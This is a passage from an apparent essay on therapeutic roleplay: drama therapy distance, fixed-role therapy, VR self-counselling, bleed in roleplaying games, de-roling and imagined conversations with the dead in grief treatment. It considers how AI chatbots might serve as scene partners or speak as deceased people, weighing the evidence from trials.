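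For the comparison, Kang recommends varying which partner comes first, leaving time between sessions, giving the AI a voice and a visible presence, and building de-roling into the system. Privacy is also a problem, because a patient who knows that a therapist will study the AI session may become as guarded there as anywhere else, and the gap would disappear. One solution is to give the therapist only summary measures and keep the transcript private.

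The remarks from Rosendorff's workshops suggest that an AI partner could change the distance between player and role, whereas Kang expects the fictional role to hold it roughly constant, so that only the partner changes. If a patient speaks flatly to the AI, she may feel less judged or may just find the scene unreal, and the difference in how she speaks to each partner would not by itself show which.

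### One bullying scene at three distances

Suppose Leah, who is 24, wants to work through being bullied when she was 13. For a year, whenever she came near one table in the school canteen, a girl called Kirsty put her bag on the empty chair, and the others used a nickname that Leah still hates. This fits the UNESCO definition of bullying in Drama Therapy Central's *Addressing Bullying in Schools Through Drama Therapy*, which requires repeated aggression and an imbalance of power, and includes hurtful nicknames and exclusion. Leah asks an AI to play Kirsty and gives it the real names, including that of her best friend, Priya.

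For a few minutes Leah copes. Then the AI, playing Kirsty, writes, "Even Priya thinks you're disgusting, Leah. Ask her." Leah's hands shake and she types "please stop". She is now under-distanced: she has stopped practising an answer and feels as if she is 13 and back at the table. The line used her real name and the present tense, and it touched on something she still fears was true.

The AI drops the part and writes, "People who bully often feel insecure. What group dynamics do you notice here?" Leah calms down and writes three good paragraphs about status among teenage girls, but they could have been about strangers. The AI was right to leave the scene, but by asking that question it moved her all the way to over-distance. This may be common, since Kang cites a comparison in which chatbots tended to reassure and explain, while human therapists drew more out of people.

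Once Leah is calm and wants to go on, a third line could bring her partway back to the scene: "Let's call her Wren. Wren carries her tray over, and the girl moves her bag onto the chair. What does Wren say?" The new name and the third person give Leah some distance from the canteen, while the bag and the present tense keep it recognisable. Leah types, "Wren says it isn't taken, you just don't want me there." Her eyes fill, and she notices that she switched from "Wren" to "me" mid-sentence. Landy would call this aesthetic distance. No experiment has shown that reaching it would leave her better off a month later.

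A therapist could choose between those lines by watching Leah's hands and breathing. A text-based AI has only what she types, and "please stop" could be Leah asking for help or Leah playing a girl who stands up to Kirsty. A one-word reply could mean that she is overwhelmed, bored or distracted. Agreeing beforehand on a word that always ends the scene would remove some of the doubt, but only if Leah remembers to use it when she is most upset.

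## Playing someone else, carry-over and leaving the role

Leah spoke as Wren for only a few minutes. Some people play a part for weeks, and their therapists hope they will keep some of the character afterwards. Players would rather leave other parts behind, such as a bully or a father who despises his son. In both cases the question is how much of the role carries over, and whether the player has any control over it.

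### Two weeks as someone else

Role reversal lasts only minutes, and Tom plays a man he already knows. The American psychologist George Kelly had his clients live as an invented person for about two weeks, a method he called fixed-role therapy and described in *The Psychology of Personal Constructs* (1955).

The client starts by describing himself in the third person, as a sympathetic friend might. The therapist then writes a sketch of a new character with a different name. Kelly preferred a character who cared about things the client had hardly considered, rather than the client's opposite. For a student preoccupied with being correct, he wrote Kenneth Norton, a man who listens so well that people feel he has known them for years. If the client doesn't find the character believable and likeable, the therapist changes the sketch.

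For the next two weeks the client rereads the sketch several times a day and tries to work, eat and talk as the character would, without telling anyone. He and the therapist rehearse his upcoming meetings. At the end he stops playing the character, and they discuss what happened. Kelly wanted the student to find out that habits he had thought were fixed could change, and that other people would then treat him differently. He did not expect the student to turn into Norton.

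There is little trial evidence for fixed-role therapy. *Initial Study Using Fixed-Role and Rational-Emotive Therapy in Treating Public-Speaking Anxiety* (Karst and Trexler, 1970) compared it with a therapy that disputes irrational beliefs and with no treatment. Both therapies did better than no treatment on some of the students' own ratings, but the trial was small and public-speaking anxiety is a narrow problem.

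An AI could draft the sketch and play a colleague in the rehearsals. It would be a poor substitute for the two weeks themselves, because Kelly's clients learned from the reactions of real people who didn't know the client was acting.

### Taking advice from Freud

People often reason more wisely about a friend's problem than about their own, a pattern psychologists call Solomon's paradox. Mel Slater's research group in Barcelona has used virtual reality to let people approach their own problem as if it were a friend's.

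In *Conversations between self and self as Sigmund Freud* (Osimo, Pizarro and colleagues, 2015), each participant wore a headset and had a virtual body that looked like him and moved when he moved. He described a personal problem to a virtual Sigmund Freud across the room. Then he switched into Freud's body, watched a replay of himself explaining the problem, and gave advice. Back in his own body, he heard the advice in a deepened version of his own voice. He could keep switching until he had nothing more to say.

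Twelve men did this twice, a week apart, with a different problem each time. In one session the adviser was Freud, and in the other it was a second copy of the participant. Their mood improved in both, but more with Freud. The 95% confidence interval for Freud's advantage on the mood questionnaire ran from 0.14 to 8.02 points, so the true difference could be close to zero. Another ten men advised themselves as a Freud whose body did not follow their movements. Their results on the mood questionnaire did not differ significantly from those of the men whose Freud moved with them, but they gained less on a simpler rating of happiness. The 22 men were mostly in their twenties, and the researchers accepted only problems that they rated at 4 or below on a ten-point scale of discomfort.

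One man complained that his boss spoke to him rudely. Speaking as Freud, he suggested talking to the boss, then replied as himself that he had tried. He may have suspected all along that he might have done something to upset the boss, but he raised the possibility only when he was back in Freud's body.

Slater, Neyret and colleagues (2019), in *An experimental study of a virtual reality counselling paradigm using embodied self-dialogue*, tested whether talking about a problem to a virtual Freud helps as much as swapping bodies with him. One group of 29 people swapped bodies with Freud, while another 29 talked to a Freud that followed a script. A week later, 86% of those who swapped said they were doing, feeling or thinking something differently, compared with 48% of the others. But discomfort from the problem fell by about the same amount in both groups, as did scores for depression, anxiety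 and stress.

The scripted Freud was also a weak comparison. The share of his group reporting a change was almost the same as before they put on the headset, and in interviews they mostly credited the study's three sessions with making them think about the problem. A current language model would respond to what people said, so it would be a stronger comparison. *AI-Enhanced Virtual Reality Self-Talk for Psychological Counseling* adds AI to the body swap itself, but it is an early qualitative study and can't show whether people end up better off.

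The method suggests a way to use AI characters that doesn't depend on the AI giving good advice. Tom could ask the model to play Tom, repeating the worries he has typed, while he answers as an uncle he trusts. The advice would then be his own, as it is in chairwork. But typing as an uncle is much less vivid than looking down at Freud's hands, so the effect may not be the same.

### Avatars that change their users

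An **avatar** is the figure that represents a user in a virtual world. In *The Proteus Effect* (2007), Yee and Bailenson reported that people with taller avatars bargained harder over how to split a sum of money. Slater and colleagues list several similar later findings. Adults given a child's virtual body overestimated the size of objects, compared with adults given an adult body of the same height. White participants drummed more vigorously in a casually dressed, dark-skinned body than in a formally dressed, light-skinned one. People with low self-esteem did better on a thinking task when their avatar looked like Albert Einstein.

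One explanation is that people act as they expect their character to act, as the children playing Batman may have done. If so, an avatar can also bring out stereotyped behavior, and the drumming result seems to be an example.

Studies of how avatars affect racial bias have had conflicting results. Slater and colleagues write that white people in a dark-skinned virtual body typically show less implicit racial bias afterwards, as measured by reaction times. But Groom, Bailenson and Nass (2009), in *The Influence of Racial Embodiment on Racial Bias in Immersive Virtual Environments*, found more bias in people with Black avatars. A meta-analysis by Ratan and colleagues (2020) put the average influence of an avatar on its user's behaviour at small to medium. Most of these experiments measure people during a short laboratory session or just after it, so they provide little evidence about whether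 any change lasts a month. A typed character with no visible body might have an even smaller effect.

### Actors and people paid to play patients

Actors spend far longer playing other people than participants in an experiment do. Brown, Cockett and Yuan (2019), in *The neuroscience of Romeo and Juliet*, scanned the brains of trained actors while they answered hypothetical questions, sometimes as themselves and sometimes as Romeo or Juliet. When they answered in character, activity fell in areas near the midline of the frontal lobes that people tend to use when thinking about themselves. *The "Who" System of the Human Brain*, a review of how the brain represents oneself and others, discusses the result under the heading of self-suppression.

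Another way to study this is to measure how strongly actors' brains respond to something that refers to them, such as their own name. *Theatre-Neuroscience* describes an experiment at University College London in which pairs of actors rehearsed a scene while wearing caps that track blood flow in the brain. Both experiments concern what happens during a performance, so neither could show that an actor's sense of self is weaker afterwards. Even during a performance, actors need some awareness of who they are to follow their cues.

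There is some evidence of distress among actors, but its cause is unclear. In *Holding a Mirror Up to Nature*, Thomson and Jaque (2012) found more dissociation (feeling detached from oneself or one's surroundings) and more unresolved grief and trauma in professional actors than in a comparison group. Acting might cause these differences, but it is at least as likely that people who already become absorbed in imagined worlds easily, or who have painful things to express, are drawn to acting.

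Medical schools hire people to play patients so that students can practise. These **simulated patients** are in some ways closer to users of AI characters, because many aren't trained actors and they repeat the same distressing conversation many times. In *Experiences of simulated patients in clinical skills laboratory*, participants described tiredness and agitation after difficult scenarios. In *Capturing and cultivating the simulated patient/participant (SP) experience*, one person had played a patient receiving bad news about 28 times by their own count. They did not find it taxing "because I'm not drawing on any personal thing", which drama therapists would recognise as distance from the role.

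*Developing Simulated and Virtual Patients in Psychological Assessment* used psychologists and psychotherapists rather than actors, out of concern that actors might struggle to leave the role of someone with a severe disorder. The clinicians could withdraw at any time, and the study noted no harm in 294 simulations. That is reassuring about trained clinicians with colleagues to talk to, but someone alone with a chatbot is in a different situation.

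Playing a patient can also have useful effects. *Working as simulated patient has effects on real patient life* cites earlier research in which simulated patients watched their own doctors more closely and took a more active part in appointments. They may have learned how a consultation works rather than carried anything over from the character they played.

### Bleed

Players of live-action roplay, or **larp**, act out a story in costume, sometimes for several days. They call carry-over **bleed**. In bleed-in, something from the player's life enters the game, as when two players' quarrel turns into a feud between their characters. In bleed-out, something from the character enters the player's life. *Ritualizing Larp*, a guide from the larp publisher By Night Studios, gives the example of a player who feels more confident after playing an influential vampire. It treats bleed as neither good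 nor bad in itself.

Much of the writing on bleed is theory or players' accounts. Leonard and Thurman, in *Bleed-out on the Brain*, suggest that hormones linked to trust could bond players whose characters have been through something together, but they apply findings from elsewhere and did not measure hormones at a larp. *Infectious Imagination*, a philosophical essay, separates two kinds of carry-over. A feeling can linger straight after a scene because it was so much like a real one. A habit can also form slowly through repetition, which the essay illustrates with a single case, an actor called Allen who rehearsed his character's walk so often that he began walking that way offstage.

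Scholte Albers and de Wit, in *Bleed in Dungeons & Dragons*, ran an experiment. In Dungeons & Dragons, players speak as characters they have invented while a game master describes the world and plays everyone else. The researchers randomly assigned 42 players to create a character with a personality like their own, like their ideal self's, or opposite to their own. After three months of online play, the players rated from 1 to 5 how much had carried over from them to their character and from their character to them.

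| Character | Players | From player to character | From character to player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the player | 18 | 3.07 | 2.78 |
| The player's ideal self | 13 | 3.31 | 3.19 |
| Opposite to the player | 11 | 3.22 | 3.49 |

People who played characters opposite to themselves reported the most carry-over from the character. The difference between them and people who played characters similar to themselves was d = 0.8, but the groups were small and the 95% confidence interval runs from just above zero to about 1.6. Players who had spent more hours in character did not report more carry-over, which doesn't fit well with the idea that it builds up through repetition.

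The measure is also new and rather weak, because its questions did not group together statistically as the researchers had planned. Players answered them only at the end, so the answers cannot show whether their personalities had changed. A questionnaire would also miss the kind of change Hugaas proposes in *Bleed and Identity*, in which a role can alter how players see themselves without their noticing.

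Some people may be more susceptible to carry-over than others. *Identity fusion between imaginary characters and oneself during moral dilemmas* (Holmes, 2025) reports two studies in which people who generally felt more affected by imagined things were also more affected by a newly invented character. If that holds outside the laboratory, an average across all players would be a poor guide to what happens to the most absorbed ones.

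If the findings apply to Tom, playing his father might affect him more than playing himself would. Because of bleed-in, a bad day with his manager may also lead him to describe a harsher father to the AI than the one he will actually meet, and the AI can't correct him.

### Roleplaying games as treatment

If carry-over is real, a therapist might help a shy person by giving them a bold character to play. Billieux, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Can playing Dungeons and Dragons be good for you?*, tested a ten-week programme along these lines. They recruited 20 socially anxious video gamers in Switzerland, none with a diagnosed disorder, and had them play in groups of five. The sessions became more demanding, moving from fighting goblins to negotiating with a hostile dragon and arguing over how to divide treasure, and by the end each player ran a scene as game master.

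The study had no control group, so the researchers compared each player's scores with their own scores over the three weeks beforehand. Avoidance of social situations fell by 0.47 on a measure similar to Cohen's d, with a confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.76. Fear of those situations fell by only 0.20, and the interval included zero. About a third of the 18 who finished improved by more than measurement error would explain. Two players left early because they found the sessions too stressful, and loneliness got worse for several others.

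Playing a bold character seems to have had little lasting effect in itself. Fourteen of the 18 players were assertive when the group divided the treasure, but after ten weeks 17 of the 18 reported no change in how assertive they were in real life, and one reported being less assertive. Their views of themselves barely changed either. They may have become less avoidant because they spent ten evenings in a room with strangers, which is close to a standard treatment for social anxiety. Someone who plays the same adventure with an AI at home would not get that time with strangers.

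Other studies found better results for self-image, though their designs are similar or weaker. In *A Study on the Efficacy of the Tabletop Roleplaying Game* (2024), Merrick, Li and Miller measured people four times over a course of play. According to the roleplaying news site EN World, 25 people played for an hour a week for eight weeks, and their depression, stress and anxiety fell while their self-esteem rose. The two teams used different questionnaires, which may explain part of the disagreement.

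Dolan (2026), in *Tabletop games like D&D act as "drama therapy in the wild"*, describes a survey of 149 gamers by Jeffrey Snodgrass and colleagues. People who saw their character as blended with themselves, or as a separate person, reported larger improvements in how they saw themselves than people who treated it as a game piece. Some players told interviewers they had deliberately given a character a trait they disliked in themselves, and had become kinder to themselves as a result. The survey can't show whether the bond or the improvement came first, since people who are doing well may form warmer bonds with their characters.

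Researchers in Sydney have registered a randomised trial with a better comparison. In the trial, listed in the Australian and New Zealand trials registry (ANZCTR) as *Therapeutic Dragon Taming*, one group will play Dungeons & Dragons for eight weeks while the other plays ordinary board games with the same lead facilitator. This controls for company and attention, but the roleplaying group also gets elements of cognitive behavioural therapy, so if it does better, the acting may not be the reason. The registry has posted no results.

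### How people leave a role

The Sydney researchers end each main session with 15 to 30 minutes of feedback, teaching and de-roling. They define de-roling as making sure participants have completely shifted out of the fictional character and back into everyday life. One reason to do this deliberately, according to By Night Studios, is that agreeing that something is only a game doesn't always get people out of it smoothly.

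Practice varies, but this invented example shows a typical sequence for leaving a role. Marcus, a group member, has just spent half an hour playing Tom's father. He first says, "I'm not Tom's father. I'm Marcus, and I teach geography." This is partly to help Tom see him as Marcus again when they have tea afterwards. Marcus then takes off the father's cardigan and hands it back. He leaves the father's chair, shakes out his arms and sits somewhere else, so that his posture and view change.

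Last, he says what he is leaving and what he wants to keep. He might leave the contempt he felt when Tom stumbled over his words, and keep the discovery that silence was easier than asking a question. A simulated patient in the study of bad-news scenarios compared leaving the role to hanging up a jacket with the character's problems in it and walking away until the next performance.

The last step of de-roling lets people keep part of a role. Kelly wanted his student to keep some of Kenneth Norton, and a therapist who told the student to drop the whole role at the end would have lost the benefit. The step also lets the group notice if someone can't find anything to leave behind, or says he is fine in the father's clipped voice.

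Therapists and larp organisers recommend these steps from experience, and controlled tests of them are hard to find. Researchers could easily test them by having everyone play the same hostile scene, then giving half of them ten minutes of de-roling and the other half ten minutes of chat about something unrelated. The chat group would control for the anger that fades with time anyway. If the two groups felt the same that evening and a week later, de-roling would add little beyond an ordinary break. Researchers could also drop one step at a time to find out which ones matter.

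### How an AI system could end a scene

Kang advises building de-roling into an AI drama partner but gives no specific steps. Most of the steps Marcus followed, however, have some equivalent in software.

The simplest is a clear ending. When Tom finishes his scene, the system could say that the kitchen scene is over and that an AI was playing the father. The father's name and picture would disappear, and in a voice system the voice would change. These are the closest equivalents to a cardigan and a chair. The system could also suggest that Tom stand up and go into another room, since his body was part of the scene too.

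After the scene, the system could summarize it in its own voice. It might write that Tom told his father he had wanted to be asked how he was, and that his father said sorry. Tom did say this in the scene, but the apology is fiction, and a neutral summary could make it sound like news about a real man. A better summary would state that the apology was invented and that his father may not offer one. The system could then ask Tom what he wants to keep from the scene and what he wants to leave.

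Asking the model to stop playing the father isn't enough to get it fully out of character, because the father's lines and any instruction never to break character are still in the text it is continuing. Developers could replace the instructions when the scene ends. They could also pass the transcript to a second model that never played the father, like the separate coach in the managers' training system.

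Changing a name or setting between scenes is useful. If Tom is still shaking but wants to try again, the father in the next scene could be called Frank and live in a different town. The self-distancing experiments lend this some support, though none of them tested it.

Billieux and colleagues also let any player use an "X card" at any moment to skip a scene, and nobody would ask why. Software could copy this with a button beside the chat. Such a button would have settled what Leah meant by "please stop", since only the player can press it.

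It is harder to decide how long the pause before the next scene should be. *Framework proposal for Role-Playing Games as mental health intervention* describes a programme that followed 90 minutes of play with an hour of feedback, which is far more than most people would accept from an app. A compulsory wait after every attempt would also interrupt Tom's twenty tries at his opening sentence. It would make more sense to let him repeat a line freely and pause only after a full scene or after he has pressed the button. If he stops because he is upset, the system should keep talking to him as itself, because a locked screen at one in the morning would end the role but leave him alone with the feeling.

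## Imagined conversations with the dead in grief treatment

Grief therapists ask some mourners to hold a conversation with the person who died, speaking as themselves and then answering as that person. Tom can visit his father and find out how close his rehearsals came to the real man, but a mourner can't check the imagined answers this way.

Therapists use this exercise carefully because imagining the dead can also keep people stuck in grief. Shear and Bloom (2016), in *Complicated Grief Treatment*, describe mourners who spend much of their time daydreaming, or seeking out sights and smells that make them feel close to the dead person, and find it harder to adapt as a result. An imagined conversation also evokes the dead person's presence, so whether it helps depends a lot on when and how the mourner does it.

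### Theories of grief

Many twentieth-century therapists followed Freud in thinking that mourners had to detach themselves from the dead. In the 1990s, researchers began to argue that healthy mourners often keep up some relationship with the person who died, which they called **continuing bonds**. A widow who still asks herself what her husband would have said about the new car may be coping well. But a healthy bond includes accepting that he has died. The Center for Prolonged Grief's *Practice-Focused Training in Prolonged Grief Disorder Therapy* (2022), a course for therapists at Columbia University, teaches that hoping the person might reappear gives some relief at first but eventually adds to the longing.

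In the **dual-process model**, which Margaret Stroebe and Henk Schut published in 1999, mourners move back and forth between facing the loss and rebuilding their lives. A man might cry over photographs in the morning and learn to cook his wife's recipes in the afternoon. The American Counseling Association's *Grief and Loss* lists imagined conversations with the dead and letters to them among the ways of facing the loss. According to the model, someone who talked to the dead every evening and did little else would be neglecting the task of rebuilding their life.

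Most people's grief eases without treatment, but people whose grief does not ease may be diagnosed with **prolonged grief disorder**. The World Health Organization's definition requires persistent longing for or preoccupation with the dead person, along with intense emotional pain and serious difficulty in daily life. These symptoms must last at least six months, or a year for adults under the American diagnostic manual, and the WHO also requires that they clearly exceed what the person's culture expects. *Feasibility, acceptability and potential effects of internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy* (2026) states that up to 10% of mourners have clinically relevant prolonged grief after natural deaths, and as many as 50% after suicides, homicides and accidents.

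### One mourner, two chairs

Daniel, an invented patient, is 41, and his mother, Irene, died fourteen months ago. They had quarrelled about selling her house, and he let her last phone call ring unanswered. His therapist puts an empty chair in front of him and asks him to picture Irene in it, with her coat on and her handbag on her knee.

Daniel starts by telling the therapist about Irene. "She was always difficult about money," he says. The therapist asks him to say it to Irene, and it becomes "You made me feel like a thief." After a few more minutes, he says, "I saw your name on the phone and I let it ring."

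The therapist asks him to change chairs and reply as his mother. "I was only ringing about the boiler," he says, and after a while, "I wasn't cross any more. You know I never stay cross." He moves back and tells her that he would have rung on Sunday, as he always did. He can change chairs again if either of them has more to say. Afterwards he and the therapist talk about what he noticed.

Daniel speaks for both himself and Irene, so he hasn't found out why she rang, and her forgiveness is only as reliable as his knowledge of her. But he knew her for forty years, and it was only when he had to speak as her that he remembered she never stayed cross. He also knows the words are his own, so he is unlikely to mistake them for a message from her.

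The exercise is limited because a mourner can voice only what he can imagine. If Daniel believed that his mother despised him, he might sit in her chair and say so in her voice. The therapist could then ask what else Irene would say, or send him back to his own chair to answer her.

### Trials of the empty chair

Paivio and Greenberg (1995), in *Resolving "Unfinished Business"*, tested this kind of dialogue with 34 clients who had unresolved feelings about someone important to them. The researchers randomly assigned clients to therapy that used the empty chair or to a group that taught them about unfinished business. The therapy clients improved more on every measure, and most made clinically meaningful gains. They had kept those gains a year later, although the researchers followed up only the clients who had received the therapy. The trial covered unfinished business in general, not bereavement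 specifically. It also compared a whole course of therapy with a class, so the therapist may have contributed as much to the improvement as the empty-chair dialogue did.

*Chairwork in individual psychotherapy* (Pascual-Leone and Baher, 2023), a later analysis, pooled studies of chairwork of all kinds. In a single session, chairwork did much more than a therapist's empathic responses to deepen clients' experiencing, meaning how closely they attended to their feelings and made sense of them (d = 0.90). Symptoms also fell a great deal between the start and end of a single-session study (d = 1.73), but they fell by almost exactly as much with other methods (a difference of 0.02). Daniel could therefore engage more deeply with his feelings during chairwork and still be no less depressed afterwards than if his therapist had used another method.

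Repeated use looks more promising. Treatments that used chairwork several times did better than treatments without it by 0.40 standard deviations, which puts their average patient ahead of about 66% of patients in the other treatments. Some of this advantage may come from the rest of the therapy, since therapists who often use chairwork tend to work differently in other ways, and Pascual-Leone and Baher found signs that the type of therapy made a difference.

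*Experiential therapies including Chairwork* (Ottingerová, Halamová and Szitás, 2026) reviews the randomised trials published up to August 2024. The provisional abstract, *The Efficacy of Chairwork Interventions* (2025), counts 22 trials and describes the support for chairwork as robust. It also gives two different ranges for the effect sizes, 0.20 to 1.73 and 0.07 to 3.6. With ranges this wide, an average would be a poor guide to the effect of any particular use of a chair. The conditions listed in the abstract include depression, childhood trauma and unfinished business, but not prolonged grief.

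Gamoneda, Caperos and colleagues (2026) write in *Emotion-focused therapy in the treatment of prolonged grief disorder* that no randomised trial has yet tested this therapy, which relies heavily on imagined dialogues, for the disorder. They plan one with 128 adults. Half will see a therapist for eight to ten sessions, and the other half will do self-help exercises based on the same therapy. The trial should therefore show more about what a therapist adds than about what the dialogue adds.

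### The conversation in a 16-session treatment

Katherine Shear, a psychiatrist now at Columbia, developed the best-tested treatment that includes an imagined conversation with the dead. She called it complicated grief treatment, after the older name for the disorder. Patients usually have the conversation in session 11 or 12.

| Sessions | What the patient does |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Describes the dead person and the death, starts a daily grief diary, picks a personal goal, and brings a friend or relative to the third session |
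| 4–9 | Retells how they learned of the death, listens to the recording at home, returns to places they have avoided, and begins collecting memories |
| 10 | Reviews progress with the therapist |
| 11–16 | Holds the imagined conversation, continues with goals and avoided places, and prepares for the end of treatment |

In Shear and Bloom's version, which uses no second chair, the patient closes her eyes and imagines being with the person soon after the death. She knows that the person has died, but imagines that they can hear and answer. She speaks for about five minutes, then replies as the dead person, and alternates between the two for 15 to 20 minutes in all. The Center for Prolonged Grief's course suggests 10 to 15 minutes of conversation, distress ratings before and after, and about ten minutes of discussion.

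Shear and Bloom illustrate this with a patient called Grace, whose sister Jane had died of AIDS four years earlier. Grace had left the hospital room to find a nurse, and Jane died before Grace got back. By session 11, Grace had told the story of that morning several times, eaten lunch at a restaurant she used to avoid because she and Jane often met there, and laughed about how Jane bullied her when they were children. She was still uneasy about speaking to her sister, and the therapist gently encouraged her but left the decision to her.

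Grace began by apologising for not being there at the end. She was more bothered that she had encouraged Jane to stay with an unfaithful husband. She said Jane might never have caught the virus if she had left him. The therapist suggested that Grace answer as Jane. In that role, Grace said that the decision had been Jane's own, and that Grace had wanted her to stay mainly for the children's sake. Still speaking as Jane, she said she had been sad to see Grace avoid the family, and asked her to be there for the children. Grace promised she would.

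The reply comforted Grace, countered her guilt with facts she already knew, and directed her towards people who were still alive. But Shear and Bloom chose the case to explain their own treatment, so it can't show how often the exercise goes this well. Much of Grace's improvement also came before she spoke as her sister. By then, her distress had fallen and she had begun seeing Jane's family again.

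### How much credit the conversation deserves

*Optimizing Treatment of Complicated Grief* (Shear, Reynolds and colleagues, 2016) tested the treatment with 395 adults in four American cities. Everyone received either an antidepressant or a placebo, and some were randomly assigned to have the 16 therapy sessions as well. After 20 weeks, evaluators who did not know who was having therapy judged whether each person's grief was at least "much improved".

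Among people taking the placebo, 82.5% of those who had the grief treatment improved that much, compared with 54.8% of those who did not have it. That is one extra person responding for every 3.6 treated. At week 20, 6.7% of the treated placebo group reported thoughts of suicide, compared with 19.0% of the untreated placebo group. The antidepressant did not significantly improve the results for grief, but it did reduce depression in people who were also having the therapy.

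These are good results for a condition that had lasted years in many participants, whose median time since the death was 2.3 years. More than half of the placebo group also improved markedly, without any of the treatment's special exercises. Their regular visits with a clinician who listened, explained grief and encouraged them to resume normal activities may have helped a good deal.

The trial can't show what the imagined conversation contributed, because the people who had it also kept the diary, retold the death, went back to avoided places and brought in a relative. They also spent many more hours with a therapist than the placebo group did. An earlier trial by Shear's team is some evidence that those hours weren't the whole explanation. About 70% of older adults in that trial improved with the grief treatment, compared with 32% who had interpersonal therapy, an established talking treatment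 for depression, according to the medical news site MDedge. Something in the grief treatment besides time with a therapist probably helps, but it could be the imagined conversation or any of the other parts.

Researchers could test whether the imagined conversation helps by giving everyone the first ten sessions and then choosing at random who has the conversation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a small benefit of 0.2 standard deviations, they would need about 390 people in each group, roughly as many as Shear and colleagues had in all four of their groups together.

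### Reliving the death

Bryant, Kenny and colleagues (2017), in *Treating Prolonged Grief Disorder*, came closer to testing one component of treatment. All 80 of their patients in Sydney had ten group sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy and four individual sessions. The researchers randomly assigned patients to one of two kinds of individual session. One group had **exposure**, in which people deliberately face what they have been avoiding. For 40 minutes at a time, they relived the death aloud, starting from the moment they became aware that the person was dying. The other group talked about whatever they liked with a supportive therapist.

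Two years later, four of the returning patients in the exposure group (17%) still had the disorder, compared with eight (50%) in the other group. The difference in symptoms was large, with an effect size of 1.15. But only 41 of the 80 patients returned, and these counts are small, so the true difference could be much smaller.

Both groups had also written letters to the dead during the group sessions. A letter resembles the first half of an imagined conversation, but because everyone wrote them, letters can't explain why the exposure group did better. Bryant and colleagues suggest that the letters may have helped the patients without exposure, who also improved substantially. Still, the comparison provides stronger evidence for facing the death than for addressing the person who died.

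The order may also matter. Bryant and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which patients did better when exposure came before work on their beliefs about the loss rather than after. This fits Shear's decision to put the story of the death before the conversation, although the trial didn't test a conversation. Grace's self-blame had already begun to ease as she retold her story, which may have made it easier for her to imagine a forgiving sister.

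Larger reviews have not identified which parts of treatment matter. *Grief-focused cognitive behavioral therapies for prolonged grief symptoms* (2024) pooled 22 randomised trials with 2,602 bereaved adults and found a medium effect, g = 0.65, just after treatment. The researchers tested features that might explain why some trials had better results than others, but none was statistically significant. With only 22 trials, they could easily have missed a real difference.

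*The efficacy of psychotherapeutic interventions for prolonged grief disorder* (2025) covers 30 trials and calls cognitive behavioural therapy the most effective approach. Researchers have also studied it the most, so a less familiar treatment could be as good without anyone having shown it. UNSW Sydney's *Which therapy works best to treat prolonged grief disorder?* (2024) describes a trial in which 100 adults had either cognitive behavioural therapy or mindfulness therapy. Both groups improved, but the cognitive behavioural therapy group improved more. Because the trial compared whole treatments, it doesn't show which parts of the therapy made the difference. In *The Efficacy of Bereavement Interventions*, Avis, Missler and colleagues (2025) examined 33 earlier reviews, found that 24 supported grief treatment only with conditions, and asked for more research on which features make it work.

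### When, how often and with whom

The evidence for Shear's treatment is narrow because the good results come from conversations that therapists prepared for and watched. Nobody has tested these precautions separately, so some may be unnecessary.

The deaths in Shear's trial were at least six months in the past, but some therapists start much earlier. *Systematic Early Intervention for Bereaved*, the plan for a pilot trial with suddenly bereaved families, suggests an imagined conversation or a letter five to seven weeks after the death, so that mourners can say goodbye and say things they had no time to say. In the same session, the family discusses the difference between a constructive bond with the dead and keeping them too close.

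Besides waiting, clients prepare by recalling what the person was like. The Center for Prolonged Grief's course introduces its memory questionnaires once a client has made progress in accepting the death. The questionnaires cover least favourite memories as well as favourite ones, including annoying traits and things the client doesn't miss. A mourner who has filled these in can probably speak for the person more realistically, without idealising them.

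Other treatments keep the patient aware of the death in different ways. The case report *Multi-modal motion-assisted memory desensitization and reconsolidation for traumatic grief (3MDR-TG)* describes a mother called Robin, who spoke to her dead daughter in the sixth session while walking in a virtual scene towards a photograph of the girl's grave.

Shear and colleagues excluded anyone with a history of psychosis or bipolar I disorder, a substance use disorder in the past six months, significant cognitive impairment, or suicidal plans that called for hospital care. They did accept people who had thought about dying, and more than half of their participants had wished to be dead at some point since the loss. Bryant and colleagues also excluded people with borderline personality disorder, to reduce the chance that treatment would make someone worse. The trials therefore provide no evidence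 on whether speaking to the dead is safe or harmful for the excluded groups. Therapists also advise caution with mourners who already depend on the dead person in an unhealthy way, though these mourners may be the keenest to try it.

In Shear's treatment, patients have the imagined conversation, which may comfort them, once or in a few sessions at most. They retell the story of the death, which is painful, in three to six sessions and listen to the recording every day in between. The therapist begins talking about the end of treatment several sessions ahead, so patients know that these conversations will stop.

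Finally, another person is in the room. The Center for Prolonged Grief teaches in its course that mourners need others to witness their pain without trying to fix it. Grace's therapist said little during the conversation, but she suggested the change of role when Grace was crying and blaming herself, and talked it over with her afterwards. Therapists can also make mistakes in this role. In *Chairwork in schema therapy for patients with borderline personality disorder*, three participants, 10% of the sample, felt that their therapist had pushed them to continue against their will. One had said "No, no more" and was told that there were still five minutes left.

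Some mourners have tried the exercise without a therapist present. In *Internet-Delivered Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy (iCBT) for Spanish-Speaking Adults*, Tur, Campos and colleagues (2025) adapted an imaginary conversation with the dead person from Shear's treatment and included it in an eight-module online programme. They screened out people at risk of suicide, and a therapist rang each participant for 10 to 15 minutes a week. Sixteen people used the programme, and 15 had the same treatment by video call.

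Symptoms fell considerably in both groups, but half of the online group dropped out, compared with a third of the video group. With so few people, that difference could easily be due to chance. So many participants were missing at follow-up that the researchers left those results out of their analysis. The study gives some reason to think that a carefully screened mourner can do this at home with a therapist on the phone. The participants still had to imagine the dead person's answers, whereas AI systems that speak as the dead supply them.

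## AI systems that speak as the dead

When Daniel sat in his mother's chair, he had to work out her reply himself. If he gave an AI system her old text messages and asked why she had rung that last time, it would write the reply for him. It might write that she only rang about the boiler, or that she felt unwell and wanted him to come round. Either could sound like Irene, and Daniel would have no way to find out whether either was true.

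The reply could surprise him more than his own version of Irene could. But it could also be wrong, and her spelling and jokes would make the error easy to believe. He could also ask again every night, with no therapist to end the conversations.

Some companies sell systems that speak as the dead. The CU Boulder news release *If you could chat with an AI ghost* describes Project December, which makes text chatbots from a dead person's writing, and HereAfter AI, which has people submit recordings of themselves while they are alive. Some mourners instead describe the dead person to an ordinary chatbot and ask it to play the role.

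### Speaking as the dead or about them

*Designing Conversations with the Dead* (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI that spoke as a dead person (for example, "I loved the beach") with one that spoke about them, rather like a family archivist ("She loved the beach"). The 16 participants, aged 22 to 50, each filled in a short survey about someone who had died, including what the person was like and how they talked. They then had a text chat of about 20 minutes with each version over Zoom, in random order.

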